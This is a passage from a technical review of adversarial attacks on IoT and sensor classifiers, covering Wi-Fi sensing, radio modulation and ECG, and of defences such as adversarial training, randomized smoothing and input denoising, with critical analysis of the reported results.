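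Rehman and Shafique also ran the 8-bit networks on a small computer built for edge devices. The predictions there matched the simulated ones on 95% to 98% of both clean and altered recordings. That computer is far more powerful than a microcontroller and kept some operations at full precision, so the test doesn't cover chips that can compute only with 8-bit numbers.

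## What do the attacks show about why the models fail?

To explain why a model fails, researchers need comparisons that change only one thing at a time, such as the model, the task or the type of perturbation. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes made a broad set of these comparisons for Wi-Fi sensing in a study published in November 2025 and revised in 2026. The revised version tests five network architectures on four public datasets, two of them gathered with commercial IoT devices. The simplest network was the most robust on average, and activity recognition was far easier to attack than person identification. Attacks also succeeded much less often when the perturbation had to follow the physics of a Wi-Fi channel.

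The 2025 version used a different set of networks and three datasets. It reached the opposite conclusion about small networks, and its detailed results also help test the other two findings.

### Are simpler networks more robust?

The 2025 version compared three large networks (a convolutional network, a bidirectional LSTM and an 18-layer ResNet) with three small ones. The large networks had between 227,000 and 11.2 million adjustable parameters. The small ones had between 29,000 and 82,000, but were nearly as accurate on unaltered data. Two of the three datasets record activities, and the third records the gaits of 14 people.

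The table shows average attack success rates, the share of inputs the network got wrong under attack. The white-box attacks were PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly estimates the shortest step across the nearest decision boundary. The universal perturbations had a PSR of −10 dB.

| Dataset | White-box, small | White-box, large | Universal, small | Universal, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven activities | 42.9% | 35.9% | 40.0% | 22.3% |
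| Six activities | 41.7% | 26.9% | 42.7% | 11.0% |
| 14 people | 30.4% | 25.6% | 27.4% | 9.5% |

The small networks did worse in every comparison. White-box success rates varied widely, with standard deviations of about 38 to 44 percentage points, partly because the averages combine very different budgets. Across all the networks, white-box attacks succeeded 53% to 62% of the time at a budget of −10 dB but only 3% to 6% of the time at −40 dB.

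Transfer rates differed even more. At −10 dB, untargeted examples made on one small network fooled another small network 83% of the time, compared with 16% between large networks. The rate was 10% from small to large networks and 16% from large to small.

However, the small networks also started with the same encoder. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct CSI, then replaced the reconstructing half with three different classifiers. A perturbation that disrupts the encoder's output can therefore fool all three networks. The 83% is stronger evidence of the risk of building several models on one encoder than of the effect of the number of parameters.

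This may also explain why the two versions disagree. A network can be simple because it has few layers, or small because it compresses its input heavily, and these choices may affect robustness differently.

In *On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) tested a small convolutional network, a ResNet and a classical model that uses a few hand-chosen statistics of the radio signal. The test covered four modulations. With a perturbation 25 dB below the signal, the convolutional network kept 50% accuracy, the ResNet 39% and the classical model 28%, barely better than guessing. The smaller neural network was more robust than the larger one, but the classical model, which had the simplest inputs, was the least robust.

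Attacks can transfer well between Wi-Fi models. *Evasion Attacks and Countermeasures in Deep Learning-Based Wi-Fi Gesture Recognition* reports success rates of up to 97.0% for white-box attacks and 95.6% for black-box attacks on two gesture datasets. A manufacturer therefore can't assume that a large network is safe just because an attacker has to work from a surrogate model.

### Is person identification really harder to attack?

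The revised study used untargeted attacks for activity recognition and harder, targeted ones for person identification, so its comparison cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of whether the attack was targeted.

The 2025 version separates them by testing both goals on both tasks. The fairest comparison is between the dataset with six activities and the dataset with 14 people, because both came from the same type of Wi-Fi hardware and have samples of the same size.

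| Attacker's goal | Six activities | 14 people |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 61.3% | 57.4% |
| A chosen wrong answer | 47.6% | 33.8% |

The gap between untargeted attacks on activities and targeted attacks on identity is 27.5 percentage points. When the attacks on both tasks have the same goal, the gap is 3.9 points for untargeted attacks and 13.8 for targeted ones. About half or more of the 27.5-point gap in these data therefore comes from whether the attack is targeted. This estimate is approximate because the untargeted results also include DeepFool, while the targeted results cover only PGD.

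The datasets may explain the remaining difference between the tasks. The convolutional network and the ResNet both scored 100% on identifying people and between 95% and 97% on the two activity datasets. The 14 gaits may have been easier to separate in these recordings, which would put each recording farther from the decision boundary. A dataset with hundreds of people, or several rooms, could be much easier to attack.

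The vulnerability of activity recognition also varies by activity and dataset. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that some activities were easier to hide or imitate than others, and that the pattern differed between their two datasets. GRAW's effect also varied by activity.

### How much do physical limits protect the model?

Wi-Fi channel state information (CSI) values are usually similar across neighbouring frequencies, moments and antennas, because the same room and moving body affect them all. A perturbation that changes each value independently breaks these relationships. In the revised study, requiring perturbations to preserve them cut the success rate of white-box attacks on activity recognition from 53.5% to 27.1% in one comparison and from 75.4% to 19.3% in another.

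To enforce them, the attack smooths the perturbation after every step. In outline, the update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\,\frac{S(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L))}{\|S(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L))\|_2},$$

where S smooths across frequencies, time and antennas, and the division restores the perturbation to its full budget. In the 2025 version, an extra penalty also kept the altered data statistically close to the clean data.

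This procedure may miss the strongest smooth perturbation. Suppose the gradient alternates between 3 and −1 along a series of readings, and S replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using the weights (¼, ½, ¼). A sign step alternates between +α and −α, so smoothing cancels it completely. Raising every reading by the same amount is also a smooth perturbation, and it increases the loss because each 3 outweighs the −1 beside it. The attack misses this perturbation because it takes the gradient's sign before smoothing.

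Han and colleagues' smooth ECG attack avoided this problem because it computed gradients through the smoothing step. A similar attack on Wi-Fi sensing would better test how much protection the physics provides.

The difference between the two versions is another reason for caution. In 2025, the constraints cut PGD's success rate from between 34% and 57% to 1% or less on all three datasets, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes concluded that physical constraints almost neutralised the attack. The later figures are 27.1% and 19.3%. The datasets and networks changed along with the attack's design, so the increase doesn't show how much the design mattered, but it does show that physical constraints don't always come close to neutralising the attack.

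In their early test of universal perturbations, the average success rate was 48.3% without restrictions and 22.4% when the perturbation had to preserve the channel's correlations. It fell to 0.8% when the attack also averaged its updates over batches of recordings. That averaging is a choice in the attacker's algorithm rather than a physical limit, so the 0.8% overstates how much protection the channel provides.

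All these perturbations were also digital, and a transmitter might be unable to produce even a smooth one. Testing only smooth perturbations can also miss signals that an attacker could send, because someone who controls the router can change the preamble on each frequency separately. The results support the claim that unrestricted attacks exaggerate the danger, but they don't show by how much.

### Do models rely on fragile features?

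The patterns that make a model accurate can also make it easy to fool. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training data contain patterns that predict the label well but change under tiny perturbations. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the model uses these patterns along with more stable ones.

They define a feature as a function g that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

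$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot g(x)] \ge \rho > 0,$$

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot g(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

For example, suppose a fall detector can use two features. A strong jolt has the value +1 or −1 and matches the label 90% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A faint vibration has the value +0.05 or −0.05 and always matches the label. Scaling its values to +1 and −1 gives it a usefulness of 1, so training for accuracy favours the vibration. If an attacker can shift each feature's original value by 0.1, the jolt's usefulness falls only to 0.7. The vibration's usefulness falls to −1, because the shift reverses its sign and it then indicates the wrong label every time.

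Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a new network on images that looked mislabelled. They altered each image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a wrong class, then used that class as its label. A picture of a dog might still look like a dog but be labelled "cat". They then tested the new network on unaltered images with correct labels.

When the wrong classes were chosen at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate on a dataset with ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. In a harder test, all images from the same original class were given the same wrong label. The visible content then consistently indicated the wrong answer, but the network still reached 43.7%. The tiny perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify ordinary images.

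This account explains why adversarial examples transfer between models, because separately trained models can learn the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues found that the architectures that learned most from the mislabelled images were also fooled most often by transferred examples, but they don't rule out other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one model's trained weights rather than patterns in the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are entangled with robust ones from those that are artefacts of the dataset.

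### What radio and sensor data add

Modulation recognition allows a test that isn't possible with photographs. Each modulation has a constellation, a known set of points that its transmitted symbols should fall on. If the only disturbance is random noise of a known kind, researchers can calculate the best possible classifier and the smallest change that would turn one modulation into another. That change moves each received symbol towards the nearest point of the other constellation. For example, if a symbol is at (0.7, 0.7) and the other modulation has points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the symbol should move towards (1, 0).

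Maroto and colleagues examined a convolutional network that classified 16 simulated modulations with 100% accuracy on ordinary test signals. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal reduced its accuracy to 4.8%, but the perturbations did not move the symbols towards the nearest class. The network was therefore sensitive to something other than the evidence that the best classifier would use.

In a follow-up experiment in *SafeAMC*, Maroto, Bovet and Frossard (2021) trained networks on adversarial examples. The perturbations needed to fool these networks did move the symbols towards the nearest points of the target modulation. This fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues, in which adversarial training makes a model rely less on fragile features. It doesn't prove that the original network used patterns that generalise, because a flaw in its weights could also produce perturbations that don't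 move symbols towards those points. Repeating Ilyas and colleagues' mislabelled-data experiment on radio signals would help tell these explanations apart.

Evidence from transfer is mixed. The low transfer between large Wi-Fi networks suggests that many of their errors are specific to one model. But GRAW's perturbations and Tamura and colleagues' edits to pen movements both transferred to several unseen networks, and may have done so by changing patterns that many models learn. However, GRAW's perturbations were large, and large perturbations can transfer because of their size alone.

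Some IoT tasks also depend on features that would count as fragile in a photograph. Ilyas and colleagues point out that people choose the standard of robustness, and for photographs the model's answer shouldn't change if the object still looks the same. In radio fingerprinting, tiny hardware flaws are the correct evidence of which device is transmitting, so training a network to ignore every small change could remove the information it needs.

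*SafeAMC* reports a similar problem: after adversarial training, one network could no longer distinguish QAM16 from QAM64, which has 64 closely spaced points. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the perturbation was strong enough to change the true class. A QAM64 point has to move only about 0.15 of the signal's average amplitude to reach the boundary with its neighbour, and the perturbation's amplitude was about 0.1 of that average. Some apparent failures of robustness may therefore come from allowing perturbations that are too large for the task.

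### Can an explanation reveal an attack?

Some systems show an explanation with each prediction, usually by highlighting the readings that influenced it most. A doctor might check whether an ECG model highlighted a medically relevant part of the heartbeat, and an operator might treat a sudden change in the explanations as a sign of tampering.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, designed an attack called TSEF to defeat this check. It looks for a perturbation that solves

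$$\min_{\delta}\; d\big(E(x+\delta),\, A\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) = t,\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon.$$

E is the explanation method, A is the explanation the attacker wants people to see, d measures the difference between E's output and A, and t is the wrong label.

An attack such as PGD changes almost every reading, which can spread the explanation's importance scores across the whole window. Suppose a window has 300 readings and the explanation should highlight 30 of them. If the attack adds 0.01 to the importance of each of the other 270, their total importance rises by 2.7. Wang and colleagues prove that this total grows in proportion to the number of readings outside the highlighted region, provided the explanation responds to enough of them. TSEF therefore selects a few connected stretches of the series, then strengthens or weakens frequencies within them.

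The table gives results for a transformer and TimeX++, an explanation method designed for time series. Success is the share of correctly classified inputs that received the attacker's label after the attack. Agreement measures how well the explanation picks out the intended region, with 1 as a perfect score. The first two datasets are synthetic. On the datasets where Wang and colleagues report results for random noise, the noise rarely produced the attacker's label.

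| Dataset | PGD success | TSEF success | PGD agreement | TSEF agreement | Noise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | 84.6% | 84.8% | 0.258 | 0.845 | 0.786 |
| SeqComb-MV | 74.5% | 78.9% | 0.484 | 0.661 | 0.452 |
| ECG | 94.6% | 95.1% | 0.639 | 0.713 | 0.636 |
| Wearable activity | 59.7% | 61.4% | 0.696 | 0.876 | not reported |
| Epilepsy | 19.1% | 19.9% | 0.658 | 0.912 | not reported |

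TSEF changed labels about as often as PGD while bringing the explanation closer to the intended one. But on ECGs, PGD left the explanation about as close to the intended region as random noise did. An alarm based on this measure could not easily have distinguished PGD from harmless noise, even without an attack aimed at the explanation. PGD clearly scattered the explanation more than noise did only on LowVar.

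The epilepsy result is less alarming than its agreement score suggests, because TSEF produced the intended label for only about a fifth of the recordings. The table averages success and agreement separately, so it doesn't show how often both parts of the attack succeeded on the same input. The evidence of a combined failure is stronger on wearable data, where the label changed in 61% of cases.

TSEF also needs gradients from both the classifier and the explanation method, so an attacker who lacks either one would need another approach. It can change each reading by up to 10% of the series' full range. For an accelerometer recording that runs from −1 g to 2 g, that is up to 0.3 g, which someone inspecting the readings might notice.

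An explanation that highlights the readings a model used can be accurate and still fail as a safety check, because it usually doesn't show what the model concluded from them. The same part of a heartbeat can matter for both a normal and an abnormal diagnosis, so if an attacker alters that part, the explanation may correctly highlight it even though the diagnosis is wrong. Ilyas and colleagues also point out that if a model relies on fragile patterns that mean nothing to people, an explanation can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to its users. A familiar explanation is therefore not a reason to trust a prediction, and an operator who suspects tampering needs independent evidence, such as readings from a second sensor that the attacker doesn't control.

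## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Wen and colleagues' radio attack shows why defences are hard to test. Filtering more than halved PGD's fooling rate but barely affected their attack, which computed its gradients through a copy of the filter.

An **adaptive attack** is one designed around a particular defence. If an attack designed for the undefended model fails once the defence is added, other inputs may still fool the defended model. A test is much more informative if the attacker can use the whole defended system, and a proof that covers every possible attack is better still.

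### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, usually solved approximately with PGD. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which changes the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss on the altered inputs.

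The toy fall detector was easy to fool because its absolute weights added up to 7. With the same ε of 0.1, the score of a detector whose absolute weights add up to 2 would drop only from 0.3 to 0.1, so it would still report the fall. Adversarial training favours this second detector, although its predictions on unaltered data are less confident.

The defence adds computation almost entirely during training. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes used 100 attack steps and 3 restarts, which required up to 300 gradient computations before each parameter update. The trained network runs as fast as one without the defence. Running PGD directly on the trained network is already an adaptive test, because the defence has no other component that the attack would need to account for. The CERN classifier's gain of up to 18.6 percentage points was measured in such a test.

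### Voting over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds random noise η to many copies of an input and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; P_\eta\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

A small perturbation moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so most copies of the altered input could equally have come from the original. This limits how far the vote can change. If the winning label has a share p of the votes, no perturbation with an L2 size below

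$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With 84% of the votes the radius is about σ, and with 97.7% it is about 2σ. In practice, the defender estimates p from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence. It covers adaptive attacks as well as old ones, but the device has to run the model many times for each answer.

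### How both performed on Wi-Fi sensing

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes trained both defences for perturbations 20 dB below the signal, then attacked them with perturbations only 10 dB below it, which have about three times the amplitude. They used a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 200 steps and 10 restarts. The table shows averages over five networks. The NTU-Fi data come from a laboratory and the CSI-Bench data from homes and offices.

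| | NTU-Fi, activities | NTU-Fi, people | CSI-Bench, activities | CSI-Bench, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, clean | 95.2% | 95.8% | 84.4% | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training, attacked | 36.3% | 99.9% | 9.0% | 98.5% |
| Smoothing, clean | 93.7% | 96.5% | 77.8% | 99.6% |
| Smoothing, attacked | 28.6% | 97.8% | 22.5% | 99.8% |
| Smoothing, certified | 82.1% | 82.5% | 39.1% | 86.1% |

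Neither defence made activity recognition dependable. Results also varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of about 41 percentage points for both defences on NTU-Fi activities under attack. The comparison includes no undefended network under the same attack, so it is hard to tell how much the defences helped, if at all. In the study's main test, undefended networks withstood about 41% of the 10 dB attacks on activity recognition, though that test used a weaker search and included perturbations limited by channel physics.

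The results for identifying people look excellent but are hard to interpret. Accuracy was higher under attack than without one in all four comparisons. The attacks on this task were targeted, so the study probably counted any answer other than the attacker's chosen one as a success for the defence. Even undefended networks withstood 89% of such attacks on NTU-Fi and 99% on CSI-Bench.

Certified accuracy should be the share of inputs for which the correct answer is guaranteed, so it can't exceed accuracy under an attack within the guaranteed radius. On activities, certified accuracy was far higher than accuracy under attack, which suggests that the attack was much larger than the radius. An NTU-Fi sample has 85,500 numbers. If each has a standard deviation of 1 after normalisation, the sample's L2 norm is about 292, and a 10 dB attack can move the sample by about 92. The average certified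 radius was 0.59, so the attack's budget was more than 150 times the radius if both figures use the same units.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that smoothing provides the strongest overall security, but that is doubtful for attacks of this size. They also don't say whether the attack averaged its gradients over the noise, as an adaptive attack on a smoothed network should, so accuracy could be lower under a better attack.

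The delay depends heavily on the neural network. For NTU-Fi activities, one prediction on a small device takes an estimated 1.12 milliseconds with the simplest network and 446 milliseconds with a small convolutional network. If smoothing ran 100 noisy copies one after another, these delays would grow to about 0.1 and 45 seconds. The fast network needs 42.8 MiB of memory, or about 10.7 MiB at 8 bits, which is still far too much for a microcontroller with 640 kilobytes. Rounding to 8 bits mainly saves memory, and its apparent protection often comes from misleading gradients.

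### Teaching a small radio model to resist

Adversarial training works less well on small networks. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a large and a small transformer to recognise 11 radio modulations. Under a PGD attack with a perturbation 10 dB below the noise and about 20 dB below the signal, the large transformer was 63.1% accurate and the small one 50.8%.

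They then used the large network as a teacher. A transformer divides the signal into pieces, and its attention map records how much each piece draws on every other piece. The small network learns to classify adversarial examples correctly and to produce attention maps like the teacher's:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(S(x'),\, y\big) + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \|A_T^k - A_S^1\|_2 + \sum_{k=2}^{4} \|A_T^k - A_S^2\|_2.$$

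CE is the usual classification loss, S is the small student network, T is the teacher, x′ is an adversarial example, and A is the attention map of a given layer in either network. The teacher has four layers and the student has two.

With this training, the small network reached about 63% under the same attack, roughly matching its teacher with 71% fewer parameters. Its 230,699 parameters would take up about 231 kilobytes at 8 bits each, but Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on a graphics card and didn't measure the effect of rounding the parameters to 8 bits.

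The attacker had full access to the defended network, so this is a much better test than replaying old examples. The trained network's gradients were less than a quarter as large as an ordinary network's. This could mean that the network is less sensitive, or that its gradients are a poor guide for finding attacks. When gradients are a poor guide, transferred examples often do more damage than direct attacks. Here, examples transferred from another transformer did less, leaving accuracy at 80.0%. An attack that doesn't rely on gradients would test this further. The test also used generated signals and added the perturbations in software.

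### An intrusion detector with 94.5% accuracy under attack

Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, trained XGBoost on a dataset of more than 13 million IoT traffic records with ten classes. FGSM cut its accuracy to 39.4%. After they added FGSM examples to the training data, its accuracy was 94.5% on altered records and 95.3% on clean ones.

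FGSM needs a gradient, and XGBoost's decision trees don't have a useful one. A tree that splits on whether a flow lasts more than 2 seconds gives the same output at 1.2 and 1.3 seconds, so the slope there is zero. The paper gives the standard FGSM formula without explaining where the gradient came from. The researchers may have used a neural network as a surrogate, in which case they measured XGBoost's resistance to examples transferred from that network. They also don't report the value of ε, so readers can't tell how strong the attack was.

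They report no check that the altered records could be real traffic. In Grini and colleagues' tests, removing impossible records made most attacks far less effective. If the same applies here, much of the original drop to 39.4% may have come from traffic that an attacker could never send.

The recovery may also be partly an artefact of how FGSM works. FGSM uses the correct label to decide whether each feature goes up or down, so the pattern of changes can reveal the label. A model trained on many such records could learn to use this pattern, which would raise its score on FGSM examples without making it robust to other attacks. The test used only FGSM, the same attack used in training, and didn't include an attack designed against the retrained detector.

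Even on clean data, the original detector caught only 30% of man-in-the-middle flows. This weakness barely affects overall accuracy because these flows make up fewer than one in a thousand test records. Gurung and colleagues' evidence doesn't support their description of the system as ready for real-world deployment.

### A guarantee that allows for shifts in time

Ordinary smoothing guarantees that a model's answer stays the same within a given L2 distance of the input, but L2 distance treats a small shift in time as a large change. *Fortifying Time Series* (Liu, Alpcan and colleagues, 2026) gives the first guarantee under dynamic time warping (DTW). It applies to anomaly detectors, which score each window and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. With 99.9% confidence, no altered window within a DTW distance e of the original can change the decision. The guarantee assumes that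 DTW matches readings at most four steps apart.

The first step is an L2 guarantee. The detector scores 1,000 noisy copies of the window and uses the median. If an attacker changes the window by an L2 distance of at most r, the new median must lie between the Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ) percentiles of the original scores, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With r = σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the 16th percentile is above the threshold, no change of L2 size σ or less can stop the alarm.

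The second step converts r into a DTW distance, using a quantity that can never exceed the true DTW distance. For each reading, the method finds the highest and lowest values within w steps, which form an envelope around the series. It then counts only how far the altered series goes outside the envelope. An attacker can move a reading anywhere inside the envelope without adding to this count. If Δ is the distance from each reading to the far edge of its envelope, these free moves can use up an L2 distance of

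$$R = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}.$$

Only an r larger than R leaves anything to guarantee:

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M \;\text{ if } r > R, \qquad e = 0 \;\text{ otherwise},$$

where M is the largest Δ. Take the jolt (0, 0, 1, 0) with w = 1. The values of Δ are 0, 1, 1 and 1, so R is about 1.73, and an L2 radius of 0.5 gives no DTW guarantee at all. If the jolt is only 0.1 high, R is about 0.17 and e is about 0.38. Calm windows therefore get larger guarantees than windows with sudden changes, which are often what an anomaly detector needs to find.

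The certified radii are small. Across eight datasets and three detectors, the average radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351, and the share of windows with any guarantee ranged from 11% to almost 100%. Ignoring shifts in time, a radius of 0.1 covers a change of 0.1 to one reading, or of about 0.014 to each of 50 readings.

A stable answer can also be wrong. On credit-card data, one detector's answers were guaranteed to be stable for 99.86% of windows, but its F1 score was 0.003.

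Liu and colleagues also ran Belkhouja and colleagues' DTW attack with a budget of 1.0, more than five times the average certified radius on each dataset tested. On one benchmark, the attack cut the undefended detector's F1 score from 0.682 to 0.084. Under the same attack, the score was 0.761 with ordinary smoothing and 0.948 with the new method. This improvement more likely comes from using the median and a denoising step than from the DTW guarantee, because a certificate doesn't change a detector's answers. Liu and colleagues, however, take the result as evidence that guarantees need to use DTW. The attack was mostly outside the guaranteed range, so a stronger one could do more damage.

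The defence works on detectors that are already trained, but every window needs 1,000 runs of the model. Adding more noise enlarges the guarantee but worsens detection. On data from computer servers, raising σ from 1 to 2 increased one detector's average radius from 0.121 to 0.456 and cut its F1 score from 0.673 to 0.315.

### Cleaning a radio signal before classifying it

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, train a network to recover clean radio signals from mixtures of signal and random noise η:

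$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\eta.$$

In use, the network treats every incoming signal as such a mixture with t = 0.85 and passes a cleaned version to the classifier. A lower t removes more of the perturbation but also more of the signal. Accuracy on unaltered signals was 80.4% at t = 0.90, 70.0% at 0.85 and 37.7% at 0.70.

The table shows accuracy at t = 0.85 on 24 modulations, for the weakest and strongest version of each attack.

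| Attack | Weakest | Strongest |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42.3% | 37.1% |
| Momentum FGSM | 34.6% | 22.8% |
| AutoAttack | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| DeepFool | 62.2% | 60.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 63.7% | 61.3% |

The main problem with a network trained on PGD examples was its low accuracy under every attack. It scored 30.2% against the strongest DeepFool attack and 32.1% against the strongest Carlini–Wagner attack, and the gains Liu and colleagues report imply that it scored at most about 35% even against PGD. They conclude that adversarial training generalises poorly to unfamiliar attacks, but this network's accuracy was only slightly lower against those attacks than against PGD.

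The denoiser's scores probably overstate its protection, because the paper reports no attack that computes gradients through both the denoiser and the classifier. The denoiser is a neural network that runs once per signal, so an attacker who knows it could mount such an attack, as Wen and colleagues did with a filter. Even light cleaning can undo the minimal changes that DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner make, if they were designed for the classifier alone. AutoAttack's results also suggest that the scores are too high, because it includes strong versions of PGD but did less damage here than PGD itself.

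The denoiser took 1.21 hours to train on a graphics card, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training. The larger drawback is accuracy on ordinary signals, which was at least 10 percentage points lower at the chosen setting than at t = 0.90.

### Detecting altered inputs to energy forecasters

An energy company that rents a forecaster such as TimeGPT can't retrain the model, but it can check the input. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, Ma and colleagues split each series into shorter ones, for example by taking every second reading, and compare the resulting forecasts. An attacker tunes a perturbation to the full series, so forecasts from the shorter versions of an altered input should disagree. They use only clean data to set how much disagreement triggers an alarm.

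In the main tests on three forecasters, the detector missed 0% to 8.7% of altered inputs and raised false alarms on 0% to 7.2% of clean ones. Some of these tests used only 66 clean and 66 altered series. In one test of TimesFM, the false alarm rate was 3.9%, which would mean about one false alarm a day for a company that forecasts every hour. Each check also needs two to four extra forecasts, so TimeGPT's plan of 10,000 calls for $99 a month would cover only 2,000 to 3,333 checked forecasts.

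Ma and colleagues describe two tests as adaptive. In one, they varied how the detector picks readings. In the other, the attack changed only 40% of the readings, and the detector missed 1% of the altered inputs. Neither test used an attack designed to make the shorter forecasts agree. An attacker could look for a perturbation that moves all of them in the same direction, much as a universal perturbation works on many inputs. The main version of the detector compares forecasts by correlation, which ignores their level, so (10, 12, 14) and (20, 22, 24) count as a perfect match. Versions that measure distance would detect that difference, but would still miss a shift that moved both forecasts up together.

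*Detect, Repair and Audit* also repairs suspicious inputs so that forecasting can continue. Six small models each examine a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day or the forecast's statistics, and a seventh decides whether to accept the input. The best version had F1 scores between 0.920 and 1.000, and other versions scored as low as 0.778. The researchers trained and tested the detector on the same two attack methods. Their threat model allows for an attacker who knows how the defence works, but they didn't test the defence against one.

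To repair a series, the system separates its slow trend from faster detail and shrinks the detail. With a threshold of 0.3, a detail value of 0.2 becomes 0 and a value of 1.0 becomes 0.7. It sets the thresholds by comparing the input with a similar clean stretch from the same customer's history.

The repair reduced the input's error by 35% to 83%, but the remaining error was large. The study divides the squared error by the clean series' variation, so a flat line at the clean average would score 1. Repaired inputs scored at least 1.58 in all six tests, so they were further from the clean series than the flat line would be. Windows in which demand barely changed may have inflated some of these scores. The repair still reduced forecast error in every test, by 9% to 89%.

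Repair works worst when unusual data are genuine. During rare events, 9.7% of repairs made the forecast noticeably worse, even after a safety check had blocked 45% of proposed repairs. In normal conditions, the figure was 2.1%.

The audit part uses a language model to search equipment logs for intrusions. It found 14 of 18 simulated attacks on a power grid, with five false alerts in 30 days. Those attacks involved malicious commands and falsified or disrupted communications, so the test did not cover adversarial examples.

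Detection and repair together took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst, on a workstation with a powerful graphics card. The researchers set a limit of 16 milliseconds, including the time to send the message, so a slower computer at a local control centre could easily exceed it.
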